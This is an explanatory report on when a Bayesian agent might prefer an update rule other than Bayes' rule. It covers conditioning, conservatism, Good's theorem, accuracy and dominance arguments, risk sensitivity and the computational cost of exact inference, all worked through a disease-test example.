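# When a Bayesian agent has reason not to update by Bayes' rule

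## What is a Bayesian update, and what is it to prefer another rule?

Bayesian epistemology is the part of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree and applies probability theory to it. An agent is anyone who holds beliefs and acts on them. Bayesian epistemology includes laws for how an agent's degrees of belief should fit together at one time, and a rule for how they should change when the agent gets new evidence. Under this rule, called Bayes' rule, an agent who learns E should adopt the probabilities they had already assigned on the supposition that E was true.

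A theorem shows that an ideal agent, judging by its own beliefs, expects no other way of responding to evidence to do better than Bayes' rule. The theorem requires that updating use no resources, that the agent can tell what it has learned, that it carries out the rule it picks, and that its beliefs matter only through the choices they guide. Few real agents meet all of these conditions. When one fails, an agent's own Bayesian beliefs can give it reason to want a different rule.

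### Credences and conditioning

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). An agent's prior is the set of credences it holds before the evidence arrives.

A doctor has a credence of 0.3 that a patient has a certain disease. She orders a test that comes back positive in 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy ones. Of 100 patients like this one, she expects 30 to be sick and 70 healthy. She expects the test to be positive for 24 of the sick and 14 of the healthy, or 38 people in all. So if the result is positive, her credence in the disease should rise to 24/38, or about 0.632. If it is negative, her credence should fall to 6/62, or about 0.097, because 6 of the 62 people who test negative are sick.

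This is conditioning, the standard Bayesian update. On learning E, the agent's new credence in any claim A is

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

with the prior supplying every number on the right. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, separates two things that happen in such an update. The credence in E goes to 1, and the credences conditional on E stay as they were. Together they leave the agent no freedom: if E is now certain, the new credence in A just is the new credence in A given E, and that has not moved.

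Either half can fail. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, an article on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, accordingly treats conditioning as appropriate only where experience makes the agent certain of something new and leaves its conditional beliefs alone. Jeffrey's own concern was mostly with certainty. Suppose the doctor reads the test strip in poor light and comes away 69% sure that it was positive. She has not learned "positive", so she cannot condition on it. Jeffrey conditioning handles the case by moving the credence in E to some value q below 1 and keeping the credences conditional on E and on not-E:

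new P(A) = q × P(A | E) + (1 − q) × P(A | not-E)

With q at 0.69 this gives 0.69 × 0.632 + 0.31 × 0.097, or 0.466. With q at 1 it is ordinary conditioning.

We can compare ways of changing beliefs by treating each as an update rule, a function that takes each thing the agent may learn and gives the credences the agent will hold after learning it. The agent settles on the rule in advance. The things it may learn usually form a partition, a set of possible pieces of evidence of which exactly one is true. In the doctor's case, the partition is {positive, negative}, and a rule is a pair of credences, one for each result. Conditioning is the pair (0.632, 0.097).

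An update rule must depend only on the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) therefore calls a plan "available" only if it gives the same credences wherever the evidence is the same. Without that restriction, the best rule would be to be certain that sick people have the disease and healthy people don't, which nobody could follow without already knowing who is sick.

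### The half-step rule

A non-Bayesian update is any change of credences other than conditioning the agent's prior on the proposition it has learned. Jeffrey conditioning counts as one by this definition, though a mild one. A plainer example is a doctor who reads the strip clearly and believes the test's stated accuracy, but moves only half as far as conditioning would take her. After a positive result, her credence rises from 0.3 to 0.466, halfway to the 0.632 that conditioning would give. After a negative result, it falls to 0.198. We will call this the half-step rule.

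The half-step rule is a crude version of conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs less than Bayes' rule prescribes, which psychologists have reported in people since the 1960s. In *Conservative Updating*, Kovach (2021) gives a general form of the rule, in which the new credences are a weighted average of the prior and the Bayesian result, with a weight δ on the prior. The half-step rule is the case where δ = 1/2. Kovach lets δ vary with the evidence, so an agent who gives the prior more weight when the evidence is unwelcome shows confirmation bias.

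Two doctors have already arrived at 0.466, one who could not see the strip properly and one who saw it but was stubborn. A doctor who doubts the source of the signal can arrive there too. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, describe an agent who conditions correctly but is unsure whether the signal comes from its supposed source. With trust τ, the agent treats the chance of a signal as τ times the advertised chance plus (1 − τ) times the chance under some other process. Suppose the doctor's trust is 1/2, and the other process is a defective batch of tests that comes up positive 38% of the time in sick and healthy patients alike. The chance of a positive is then 0.59 for a sick patient and 0.29 for a healthy one, and conditioning gives 0.466 after a positive and 0.198 after a negative.

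So the same pair of numbers is a non-Bayesian rule for a doctor who trusts the test, but plain conditioning for a doctor who partly suspects that the batch is faulty. More generally, *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) shows that essentially any update rule can be represented as Bayes' rule if we may choose the joint probabilities of signals and states to fit it. If we always allowed this, "non-Bayesian" would describe almost nothing. We can avoid the problem by first fixing the prior, including the agent's credences about how its evidence comes about, and only then asking whether the update results from conditioning that prior on the evidence.

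The stubborn doctor and the suspicious one also respond differently when positives are rare. If a test is positive in only 8% of the sick and 2% of the healthy, the ratio is still four to one, so conditioning at face value still gives 0.632 after a positive, and the half-step rule still gives 0.466. The suspicious doctor, with the same trust in the test and the same assumptions about a dead batch, gets 0.330. A working test now gives a positive so rarely that when she sees one, she mostly blames the batch. Noor and Yang treat this sensitivity to rarity as the behavioural sign of distrust, and compare it to suspecting a scam when a work acquaintance asks for money, because such a request is so unlikely.

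### What a rule is worth before the evidence arrives

Here, an agent prefers one rule to another if she rates it higher beforehand, averaging how well it does over everything that might happen. This average, weighted by the agent's prior unless another standpoint is specified, is the rule's expected value. The rating is made beforehand because almost any rule can look good after the event. For example, if the patient turns out to be healthy despite a positive result, the half-step doctor was closer to the truth than the one who conditioned.

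The quantity being averaged can be a payoff. Suppose treating a sick patient gains 10 units of health, treating a healthy one loses 10, and leaving a patient alone is worth 0. Treatment is then worthwhile when the credence in the disease is above 0.5. A doctor who conditions will treat after a positive result and not after a negative one. In 24% of cases she treats a sick patient and in 14% a healthy one, for an expected value of 2.4 − 1.4 = 1. A doctor who follows the half-step rule never has a credence above 0.466, so she never treats and has an expected value of 0.

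Her position is odd because before the test she can do this calculation and would agree that "treat if positive" beats "never treat", yet when the result is positive she does not treat. Kovach defines conservatism by this sort of reversal. In his example, an agent favours coal, grants that other energy is better if the climate is changing, hears that it is, and still favours coal. His axiom permits the reversal only where the news conflicts with the original preference.

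How much the half-step rule loses depends on the decision, because a doctor's credence affects the payoff only through which side of the treatment threshold it falls on. If treatment had been worthwhile above a credence of 0.4, both doctors would have treated after a positive result and not after a negative one, and their payoffs would have been identical.

Scoring the credence itself gives a measure that responds to every shift. Squared error assigns a penalty of (1 − p)² to a credence p in a truth and p² to a credence p in a falsehood, so lower is better. The errors are squared so that an agent with credence 0.3 expects the smallest penalty from holding exactly 0.3. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, the agent would expect to do better by pretending its credence was 0 (an average penalty of 0.30 against 0.42), and a score that rewards pretence is a poor measure of belief.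 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a score strictly proper if an agent with any given credence expects the smallest penalty from holding exactly that credence.

If the doctor ignores the test, her expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.210. Conditioning lowers it to 0.143. The half-step rule, which moves her credence half as far, lowers it to 0.159. This is three quarters of the improvement from conditioning, so the half-step rule is worth considering when full updating has a drawback.

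This report calls a reason pragmatic if it is based on the results of following a rule. Arguments from payoffs and from expected accuracy both give pragmatic reasons in this sense. Philosophers often use the word more narrowly, contrasting "pragmatic" with "epistemic" and counting accuracy as epistemic. Here, the contrast is with reasons that don't depend on results, such as that 0.632 is the credence the evidence supports.

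### Whose expectation?

Every figure in the last few paragraphs was calculated from the doctor's own prior, in which the test works as advertised. The ranking of the rules changes when a different prior is used. Suppose again that the batch may be dead, in which case 38% of results are positive whether or not the patient is ill. The table gives the expected squared error of three rules as calculated by someone sure that the test works, someone who gives even odds to a dead batch, and someone who knows that the batch is dead.

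| Who computes the expectation | Ignore the test | Half-step rule | Conditioning at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, by its own prior | 0.210 | 0.159 | 0.143 |
| An agent that doubts that prior | 0.210 | 0.193 | 0.210 |
| An outsider who knows more | 0.210 | 0.227 | 0.277 |

Conditioning does best when judged by the agent's own prior. A general proof shows that this doesn't depend on the particular numbers used. An argument that an agent should prefer another rule while judging purely by its prior must therefore drop one of the theorem's other conditions, such as the assumption that updating uses no resources.

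An agent that doubts its prior, or its ability to calculate or follow through, has reason to depart from Bayes' rule only if it cannot include that doubt in its prior. At even odds, taking the test at face value is worth no more than ignoring the result, and the half-step rule is better than either. But if the doctor can state her doubt this precisely, she can put it into her prior, and the half-step rule is then conditioning, as it was for the suspicious doctor above. She cannot do this if she only suspects that her numbers are wrong, or that someone else's are better, and has no better numbers to use.

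Economists often take the outsider's standpoint. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) describes a "paternalistic" way of valuing information, in which the agent chooses using a distorted belief and the analyst values the choice using the correct one. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) counts a prior as misspecified from the perspective of the principal, the other party in its model. The outsider in the table would prefer that the doctor move by half rather than in full, and would most prefer that she not move at all. But this gives the doctor no reason to do either, because she does not know what the outsider knows. Claims that some non-Bayesian rule "outperforms" Bayes often come from this standpoint, so it is worth asking whether the agent could have known enough to choose the rule.

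### Reasoning as a Bayesian without endorsing it

*Reflective Bayesianism* (Abram Demski, 2021) argues that a Bayesian can want another rule without contradicting herself. Demski distinguishes a simple Bayesian, who reasons by the laws of probability and updates by Bayes' rule, from a reflective Bayesian, who also accepts the claims that would justify reasoning that way. He models this on mathematical logic, where using a system is likewise distinct from holding the beliefs that recommend it. Set theory cannot prove its own consistency (unless it is inconsistent), yet mathematicians who seriously doubted its consistency would stop using it.

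Demski wrote in *Radical Probabilism* that "a Bayesian need not endorse Bayesian updates." He later considers several things a reflective Bayesian might have to believe: that her prior is the best one possible, that only observation can bring new information, that the truth (or at least a best approximation to it) is already among her hypotheses, or that her probabilities are calibrated, meaning that things she calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Conditioning does not commit her to any of these beliefs.

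A Bayesian can prefer someone else's credence to her own if she thinks that person knows more than she does but doesn't know what they think. Demski grants that she can't prefer a rival set of credences that she can write out in full, at least when she measures accuracy by squared error, because if she thought those credences better, she should already have adopted them. But suppose the doctor expects a specialist's credence to be 0.9 with probability 1/4 or 0.1 with probability 3/4, and trusts the specialist's number whichever it is. Her own credence is then the weighted average, 0.3, which has an expected squared error of 0.21. The specialist's credence has an expected squared error of 0.09 under the doctor's own prior, so she prefers it to hers even though she doesn't yet know what it is.

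She can ask the specialist and condition on the answer. Demski's more troublesome case replaces the specialist with a computation. An agent whose problem depends on the factors of a large number can reasonably trust a factoring program's output over its own guesses, and can want to replace its credences with that output, even though it has observed nothing new about the outside world. He treats this as the basis for justified non-Bayesian updates. His argument is informal, and he says that he has no formal definition of reflective belief and means to cover any reason someone might have for defending a position.

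## Why does an ideal agent expect conditioning to do best?

When the doctor judged by her own prior, conditioning beat the half-step rule on both payoffs and squared error. The same holds for any prior, any set of options and any rival rule, and the proof takes a few lines. The proof grew out of the simpler question of why anyone should look at evidence before making a decision.

### Free evidence

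In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who will condition on what she learns never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to Hosiasson, who published a version in 1931, and to Frank Ramsey, who proved it in a note that was not published until 1990, as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

In the earlier example, where treatment gained or lost 10 units, a doctor who conditioned on the test had an expected value of 1. Without the test, treating would have an expected value of 3 − 7 = −4, so she would not treat the patient and would get 0. The test helps because she can choose separately for each result.

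Each possible piece of evidence is a cell of the partition. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, sets out the inequality at the core of Good's proof, that picking the best option in each cell and adding up the results gives at least as much as picking one option for all the cells. The doctor can disregard the test result and do what she would have done without it, so she expects to do at least as well by looking. Graves extends the theorem to agents who update by Jeffrey conditioning, such as the doctor who read her test strip in poor light.

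Good's theorem applies only to an agent who will respond to the evidence properly. Suppose a doctor takes every positive result as proof of disease. Treating a sick patient now gains 5 and treating a healthy one loses 20, so treatment is worthwhile only when the credence in disease is above 0.8. She would treat nobody without the test, but with it she treats everyone who tests positive, for an expected value of 1.2 − 2.8 = −1.6. If she knows this about herself, she should pay to avoid the test. By contrast, free evidence can't lower the half-step doctor's expected value in a choice between two options, because whenever half a step carries her credence across the threshold, a full step would have done so too.

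### The proof for payoffs

Good compared looking at evidence with not looking. *Conditionalization and Expected Utility* (Brown 1976) compares conditioning with every other rule and measures the value of each rule by the choices it leads to. *Bayesian epistemology III* (Pettigrew 2012) gives the proof for a finite partition.

Let w stand for a complete way the world could be, and U(a, w) for the payoff of option a in that world. Take one cell, E. Let a be the option that looks best by the credences conditional on E, and let b be whatever option some other rule would lead the agent to choose after learning E. Since a looks best by the conditional credences,

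Σ P(w | E) × U(a, w) ≥ Σ P(w | E) × U(b, w)

where both sums run over the worlds in E. For those worlds, P(w | E) is P(w)/P(E), so multiplying both sides by P(E) gives

Σ P(w) × U(a, w) ≥ Σ P(w) × U(b, w)

So a also looks best by the agent's original prior, restricted to the worlds in E. The same reasoning works in every other cell. Summing over the cells counts each world exactly once, so the expected value of conditioning is at least as high as that of the other rule.

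The proof works because conditioning doesn't change the relative weights of the remaining worlds. Before the test, the doctor assigns probability 0.24 to "sick and positive" and 0.14 to "healthy and positive". After a positive result, she assigns them 0.632 and 0.368, which are the same two numbers divided by 0.38. So the option she thinks is best after a positive result is the one she would have picked for that case in advance.

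The inequality is weak, so another rule can tie with conditioning. The half-step rule did so earlier, when treatment was worthwhile above a credence of 0.4 and both doctors made the same choices. But Brown showed that, for any rival rule, conditioning does strictly better in some decision. The half-step rule does worse whenever the treatment threshold lies between 0.097 and 0.198, or between 0.466 and 0.632, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 0.5. For an example in the lower range, suppose treating a sick patient gains 17 and treating a healthy one loses 3, so that treatment is worthwhile above 0.15. After a negative result the half-step doctor still has a credence of 0.198, so she treats everyone and expects a gain of 3 per patient. A doctor who conditions treats only the patients who test positive, and expects 3.66.

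So an agent who doesn't know what decisions she will face has nothing to lose by conditioning and possibly something to gain.

### The proof for accuracy

In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) made a similar argument using accuracy instead of payoffs, and concluded that conditioning is the only rule that maximises expected accuracy.

*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* explains that we can't simply substitute accuracy into Brown's proof. Brown's agent chooses the option that looks best by her credences, so the first inequality is true by definition. But her credences aren't guaranteed to have the highest expected accuracy when she calculates it using those same credences. They often don't if we measure inaccuracy by plain distance from the truth. By that measure, the best rule for the disease test is to become certain of disease after a positive result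 and certain of health after a negative one. That rule has an expected distance of 0.20, compared with 0.285 for conditioning.

Greaves and Wallace therefore need a strictly proper score, such as squared error. The philosopher James Joyce has argued that any reasonable score must be strictly proper. For any set of credences, he claims, an agent could learn that they match the objective chances, and they would then be the only rational ones for her to have. If some other credences looked at least as accurate to her, she could adopt them without fault, so her own would not be the only rational ones. Alan Hájek has disputed this argument. Still, under a score that lacked something like strict propriety, an agent would have reason to change her credences even when she had learned nothing, and it would be odd to use such a score to work out how she should learn.

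With squared error, we can work out exactly what each departure from conditioning costs. If the doctor adopts credence q in the disease after learning E, her expected penalty exceeds the minimum for that cell by

P(E) × (q − P(disease | E))²

The half-step rule is off by 0.166 after a positive and by 0.102 after a negative. Its expected squared error is therefore higher than conditioning's by 0.38 × 0.166² + 0.62 × 0.102², or about 0.017 (0.1595 versus 0.1426, to four places). In the payoff version, a rule that departs from conditioning can tie with it, but under this formula any departure in a cell with positive probability increases the expected error, though a small departure increases it very little.

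### What the proof takes for granted

Each of these assumptions supports a particular step.

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| Exactly one possible piece of evidence is true, and the agent will know for certain which | Adding up the cells counts each world once, with the credences that the rule gives for that world's cell |
| Looking and updating cost nothing | U(a, w) includes the payoff of the option, with no deduction for time or effort |
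| The agent will carry out the rule it picks | The value of a rule in a cell is the value of the credences the rule gives there, rather than of others the agent may slip into |
| Credences matter only through the choices they guide, or only through their accuracy | The score in a world depends on nothing except the option chosen and the world, or the credence and the truth |
| The agent judges by its own prior | Multiplying the conditional credences by P(E) gives back the same prior that weights the final sum |
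| The agent maximises an expectation | A gain in one cell adds the same amount to the total whatever happens in the other cells |

Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, points out a further assumption, that a rule gives exactly one response to each piece of evidence. Suppose the doctor tosses a coin after a positive result and adopts 0.532 on heads and 0.732 on tails. If she thinks the coin is unrelated to the disease, this adds 0.38 × 0.1² = 0.0038 to her expected squared error. Pettigrew shows that, for payoffs, conditioning still does best against randomised rules, provided we value such a rule by averaging over its possible responses.

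But if she has no opinion about how the coin relates to the disease, we can extend her prior so that tails is itself a sign of disease. Her rule then becomes conditioning on "the test was positive and I ended up at 0.732". This works because 0.532 and 0.732 average to 0.632. Pettigrew finds that if we count a rule as rational whenever some extension of the prior makes it best, the expected-value argument can't exclude hers. As with the suspicious doctor, we have to specify her beliefs about the coin before asking whether she has conditioned.

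Pettigrew also separates planning to condition from actually conditioning. The theorems rank rules in advance, so they support the plan. Getting from the plan to the act takes a further, controversial premise, such as that a rational agent follows through on her plans. Once the doctor has seen a positive result, her prior is out of date, and it isn't obvious why she should still follow a ranking based on it. This matters little for an agent who maximises an expectation, because the option she planned to choose is also the one that looks best when the time comes. For an agent who is sensitive to risk, a different option may look best by then.

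### Agents who avoid risk

Many people would take a sure 5 over an even chance of 10 or nothing, even if the numbers already measure how much they value each outcome. Expected value ranks the two equally. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows this preference. It calculates a gamble's value by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. This is ordinary expected value when r(x) = x. If r(x) = x² instead, the even chance of 10 is worth 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.5.

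Suppose the doctor weighs risks by r(x) = x². Treating a sick patient now gains 30 units and treating a healthy one loses 10. If she conditions, she will treat after a positive result, because at a credence of 0.632 treatment is worth −10 + 0.632² × 40, or about 6. Before the test, things look different to her. Conditioning gives her a 14% chance of losing 10, a 62% chance of 0 and a 24% chance of gaining 30, which together are worth

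−10 + 0.86² × 10 + 0.24² × 30 = −0.88

The half-step rule never raises her credence enough for her to treat, so it is worth 0, and in advance she prefers it to conditioning. She would also rather have no test than have one and condition on it, so Good's theorem fails for her. *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* describes situations of this kind, in which the chance of better choices doesn't make up for the risk of misleading evidence.

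Campbell-Moore and Salow (2020), in *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive*, find the same reversal for accuracy. They first have to replace squared error, because under it a doctor with r(x) = x² and a credence of 0.3 would rate 0.5 as better and adopt it without new evidence. They instead use scores on which a risk-sensitive agent rates her own credence best. For r(x) = x², one such score divides the squared error by p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, where p is the credence.

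In one of Campbell-Moore and Salow's cases, an agent thinks a claim is 70% likely if E is true and 80% likely if E is false, and gives E even odds. She expects to do best by ignoring the evidence and staying at 0.75. On the modified score, staying put has a risk-weighted penalty of 0.375, and conditioning has one of 0.385. The difference is small, but they show that conditioning is hardly ever the best rule in advance for agents who aren't neutral about risk.

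They nevertheless argue that she should condition. Their argument uses a 100-ticket lottery based on a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. An agent holds one ticket and must choose between Safe and Risky. On tickets 1 to 11, Safe always pays $1 million, while Risky pays nothing on ticket 1 and $5 million on the other ten. Whichever she chooses, tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million in the good version of the lottery and nothing in the bad version. Many people prefer Safe in the good version and Risky in the bad one, and risk-sensitive theories are meant to allow both preferences.

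Now she learns that her ticket is one of the first eleven. She then faces the same choice in both versions, so in one of them she must abandon the plan she preferred.

Anyone who accepts risk-sensitive preferences has therefore accepted that a rational agent sometimes drops the plan she rated best. Campbell-Moore and Salow see no reason to treat plans for belief differently. Once the agent knows that E is true, she should compare credences only across the worlds where E is true, and the conditional credence does best across those worlds on her own risk-weighted score. For some choices of r, the calculation gives this answer only if they first rescale the credences or r to the probability of E. They concede that the rescaling may assume conditioning from the start, but they think critics should have to find a better method.

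Campbell-Moore and Salow's argument has two weak points. First, defenders of "resolute choice" hold that an agent should stick to her original plan even after her preferences shift. Campbell-Moore and Salow call this implausible but don't argue the matter at length. Second, the argument requires that the agent have a chance to reconsider after the evidence arrives and before she adopts new credences. They think any sensible account of updating includes such a chance, but an agent who could fix her rule in advance, with no chance to reconsider, would have a reason by her own prior to fix a rule other than conditioning. Before the test, for example, the risk-averse doctor would hand the treatment decision to someone bound to follow the half-step rule if she could, though after a positive result she would want it back.

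### An argument from dominance

An agent who rejects expected value can still agree that it is a mistake to choose an option that does worse than another however the world turns out. Decision theorists call this principle dominance, and Pettigrew and Briggs (2018) apply it to updating in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*. They score a prior and an update rule together. The penalty in each world is the inaccuracy of the prior plus the inaccuracy of the credences the agent will hold after learning the evidence in that world. They prove that if the rule is anything other than conditioning on that prior, some other pair of prior and rule has a lower penalty in every world. If the prior is coherent and the rule is conditioning on it, no other pair does. David Lewis's betting argument has the same structure, with money in place of accuracy.

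The half-step doctor shows how this works. Her prior gives 0.24 to "sick and positive", 0.14 to "healthy and positive", 0.06 to "sick and negative" and 0.56 to "healthy and negative". A rival doctor gives these 0.185, 0.175, 0.105 and 0.535, and conditions on the test result. The rival's credence in the disease is 0.29 before the test, and 0.514 after a positive or 0.164 after a negative. The table adds up the squared errors of each doctor's credences in the four combinations, before and after the test.

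| Patient | Half-step doctor | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, tests positive | 1.485 | 1.465 |
| Healthy, tests positive | 1.548 | 1.540 |
| Sick, tests negative | 2.560 | 2.550 |
| Healthy, tests negative | 0.353 | 0.346 |

The rival does slightly better in all four cases, so her package is better no matter how likely each case is.

However, the rival also has a different prior. The comparison shows that the half-step doctor's prior and rule don't fit together, but not whether she should keep her prior and start conditioning or decide that her prior was wrong. Pettigrew and Briggs accept this limit, and compare it to buying cinema tickets in the morning and selling them at a loss in the afternoon. You would have been richer if you had never bought them, but selling may still be sensible if you no longer want to go. Expected value supports a more specific conclusion, that an agent with a given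 prior should plan to update it by conditioning.

A sceptic can also object to the way the table adds accuracy before the test to accuracy after it, since someone who cares only about being accurate now has no use for that total. Pettigrew and Briggs say they aren't sure how to settle this dispute.

The argument also depends partly on expectations. Campbell-Moore and Salow point out that it requires strictly proper scores, and that a score is strictly proper only if each credence has the highest expected accuracy when that expectation is calculated using the credence itself. A risk-averse agent has reason to use a different score, so she can reject the penalties in the table before considering dominance.

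## When is exact updating not worth its cost?

Both proofs assume that updating takes no work. For the doctor this is close to true, since she only has to divide 24 by 38. But suppose she tracks 30 diseases and symptoms, each either present or absent in a patient. There are 2^30, or about a billion, combinations. To condition by brute force, she must find every combination that fits the evidence and add up the probabilities. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second would take about a second. With 60 diseases and symptoms, it would take more than 36 years.

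### Why there is no general shortcut

A Bayesian network stores only how each variable depends on the few others that affect it directly, rather than all these probabilities. If none of the 30 variables depends directly on more than three others, 240 numbers are enough to describe the whole system.

No known method does exact updating quickly on every Bayesian network. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that was fast on every network would also give a fast way to solve every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Cooper's result holds because a network can represent a logic puzzle (Huggins, 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*).

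For example, suppose a panel has n switches, each equally likely to be up or down, and there is a list of conditions such as "switch 1 is up or switch 4 is down". The puzzle is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. A network can represent the panel, with one variable for each switch and a chain of further variables that check the conditions in turn. The probability that all the conditions hold is the number of settings that work, divided by 2^n. This probability is above zero exactly when some setting works, so anyone who could always calculate it quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly.

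We might hope to get around this by settling for a rough answer. But in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximation is NP-hard too, if the method must guarantee how far off it can be. We can see why by adding a master switch and ten spare switches to the panel. A lamp lights up in two cases:

- The master switch is up and the panel meets every condition, whatever the spares are doing.
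- The master switch is down and so is every other switch, including the spares.

An agent sees that the lamp is on and wants to know the probability that the master switch is up. If no setting of the panel works, the probability is 0. If at least one setting works, the spares can be in any position, so at least 1,024 equally likely combinations light the lamp with the master switch up, and only one does with it down. The probability is then at least 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999. An estimate guaranteed to be within 0.49 of the truth would therefore reveal whether any setting works. The textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference* extends this result to any guaranteed error below 0.5. An agent can keep its error to at most 0.5 without computing anything, by always answering 0.5.

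Allowing a method to use random numbers, and to fail occasionally, doesn't help either, unless some widely held beliefs about computation are wrong.

These results concern the worst case, and many networks are much easier. Exact methods are fast when a network isn't highly interconnected. Dagum and Luby later found a fast approximate method for networks without extreme probabilities. It requires a limit on the ratio by which the probability of any outcome can change when the variables that directly affect it change. In the disease test, a positive is four times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones, a ratio the method can handle. The lamp exceeds the limit because it is certain to be off under some settings. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) points out that the method's running time grows with a power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, so each extra decimal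 place of accuracy multiplies the running time.

So the intractability results show that some agents will face problems where conditioning takes more computation than they can perform, and where even a good approximation may take too much. They don't show that any particular agent should stop conditioning.

### Counting the cost of thinking

An agent with limited resources can choose among procedures instead of assuming that it will calculate the exact answer. A procedure covers everything from receiving the evidence to acting. The agent picks the one with the highest value of

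expected payoff − expected cost of carrying out the procedure

with both expectations taken over its prior. Good called this "type II rationality", as opposed to the type I rationality of an agent that ignores the cost of thinking. Icard (2018), in *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis*, adopts a standard of this kind for agents with limited computing power and asks when such agents should be approximately Bayesian. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, use the same idea to study people. They work out which mental process would make the best use of limited resources, and argue that this can reconcile people's impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality.

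In the original treatment decision, where treating a patient gained or lost 10 units, conditioning on the test was worth 1 unit per patient. If the calculation takes 0.4 units' worth of the doctor's time and effort, she is left with 0.6. If it takes more than 1, she would do better to ignore the test. But if she follows the instruction "treat if positive", she gets the full 1 unit without needing a credence or any calculation at the bedside.

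The instruction "treat if positive" suits only this decision and this prior. If the doctor moves to a clinic where only 10% of patients have the disease, 8% of her patients will be sick and test positive, while 18% will be healthy and test positive. Following the instruction then has an expected value of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. A doctor who conditions has a credence of 8/26, or about 0.31, after a positive result and treats nobody, for an expected value of 0 before costs. The credence is useful because it can guide decisions the doctor didn't foresee.

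A cost can also give an agent reason to hold a different credence. Suppose that changing a credence is itself expensive, perhaps because many other beliefs and plans depend on it. Let the cost be c times the square of the change, added to the squared error. The best credence after learning E is then

(P(A | E) + c × P(A)) / (1 + c)

With c = 1, this is the half-step rule. Its total expected penalty is 0.176, with 0.159 for inaccuracy and 0.017 for the change. Conditioning's total is 0.210, no better than ignoring the test.

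But this argument is unconvincing unless we have independent evidence about the cost, c. For any doctor who moves part of the way towards the Bayesian answer, some value of c makes her rule the best one. If we choose c after seeing what she does, we can justify any amount of stubbornness, just as we could earlier by choosing her prior to fit.

### Deciding from a few samples

An agent can save computation by imagining a few ways the world might be and acting on those. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked in *One and Done?* how many an agent should consider if each takes time.

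In their model, an agent chooses between two options, one of which is right. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the likelier option is right. An agent that knows p chooses that option and is right with probability p. A sampling agent instead draws possible states of the world at random, each with its posterior probability, and picks the option that is right in most of them. With one sample, it is right with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.82 if p is 0.9.

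The agent doesn't know p in advance, so Vul and colleagues average over all values from 0.5 to 1, treating them as equally likely. An agent that always knew p would be right 75% of the time. The table shows how sampling agents do if each action takes five seconds and each sample takes one.

| Samples per decision | Chance of being right | Decisions per minute | Right minus wrong answers per minute |
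|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 10 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 7.5 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 6 | 2.57 |

The first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. After that, the agent gains more by moving on to the next decision than by improving the current one. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best whenever an action takes less than about ten times as long as a sample. If there is no penalty, they find that sampling is worthwhile only if an action takes at least twice as long as a sample. The averages in the table give a break-even point of three times as long.

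They suggest this explains a pattern in experiments. In one, people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified new ones. The group's average responses closely matched those of an ideal Bayesian who weighs every possible sorting rule. But most individuals answered as if they had picked one or a few rules, with more probable rules picked more often. This result fits the model, though it doesn't show that people sample because sampling saves time.

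Sampling works less well for the doctor. With one sample, she treats 63% of the patients who test positive and 10% of those who test negative, which is worth only 0.15 units per patient. Three samples raise this to 0.56, still well short of the 1 unit she gets by conditioning. Extra samples help most when the evidence favours one option without settling the matter, as it does when a positive test puts her probability of disease at 0.632.

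The model also assumes that an agent can draw samples from the right distribution, which may be as hard as conditioning. In the lamp puzzle, if any setting of the panel works, then more than 99.9% of the combinations consistent with a lit lamp contain a working setting, so a single sample would almost certainly reveal one. An agent that could always sample with little computation could therefore solve the puzzle with little computation, which the intractability results rule out in general.

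### Learning with a limited memory

An agent may be able to process each piece of evidence as it arrives but not remember it all. The economist Andrea Wilson (2014) studied the best way for such an agent to learn. Her agent must choose between two options after receiving a sequence of signals, and its memory has only K possible states. Jakobsen (2025), in *Coarse Bayesian Updating*, explains that in Wilson's best procedure each memory state stands for a range of Bayesian credences. When a new signal arrives, the agent works out an interim credence, finds the range that contains it, and keeps only the credence that represents that range. The best ranges depend on the signals, the stakes and K.

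A simpler procedure, though not necessarily the best one, shows what an agent loses by having a limited memory. Suppose the doctor can repeat the disease test as often as she likes, with independent errors, but can keep only one of four notes on a patient: "almost certainly healthy", "probably healthy", "probably sick" or "almost certainly sick". She moves one note toward "almost certainly sick" after each positive result and one note toward "almost certainly healthy" after each negative, and keeps the same note if she is already at that end.

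In a sick patient, positives are four times as common as negatives. Over a long series of tests, the doctor therefore has each note four times as often as the one below it, in the proportions 1 : 4 : 16 : 64, which add up to 85. For a healthy patient, the proportions are reversed. With a prior of 0.3, the credences that fit the four notes are 0.007, 0.097, 0.632 and 0.965. She treats the patient if the final note is one of the top two, so she chooses correctly in 80 cases out of 85.

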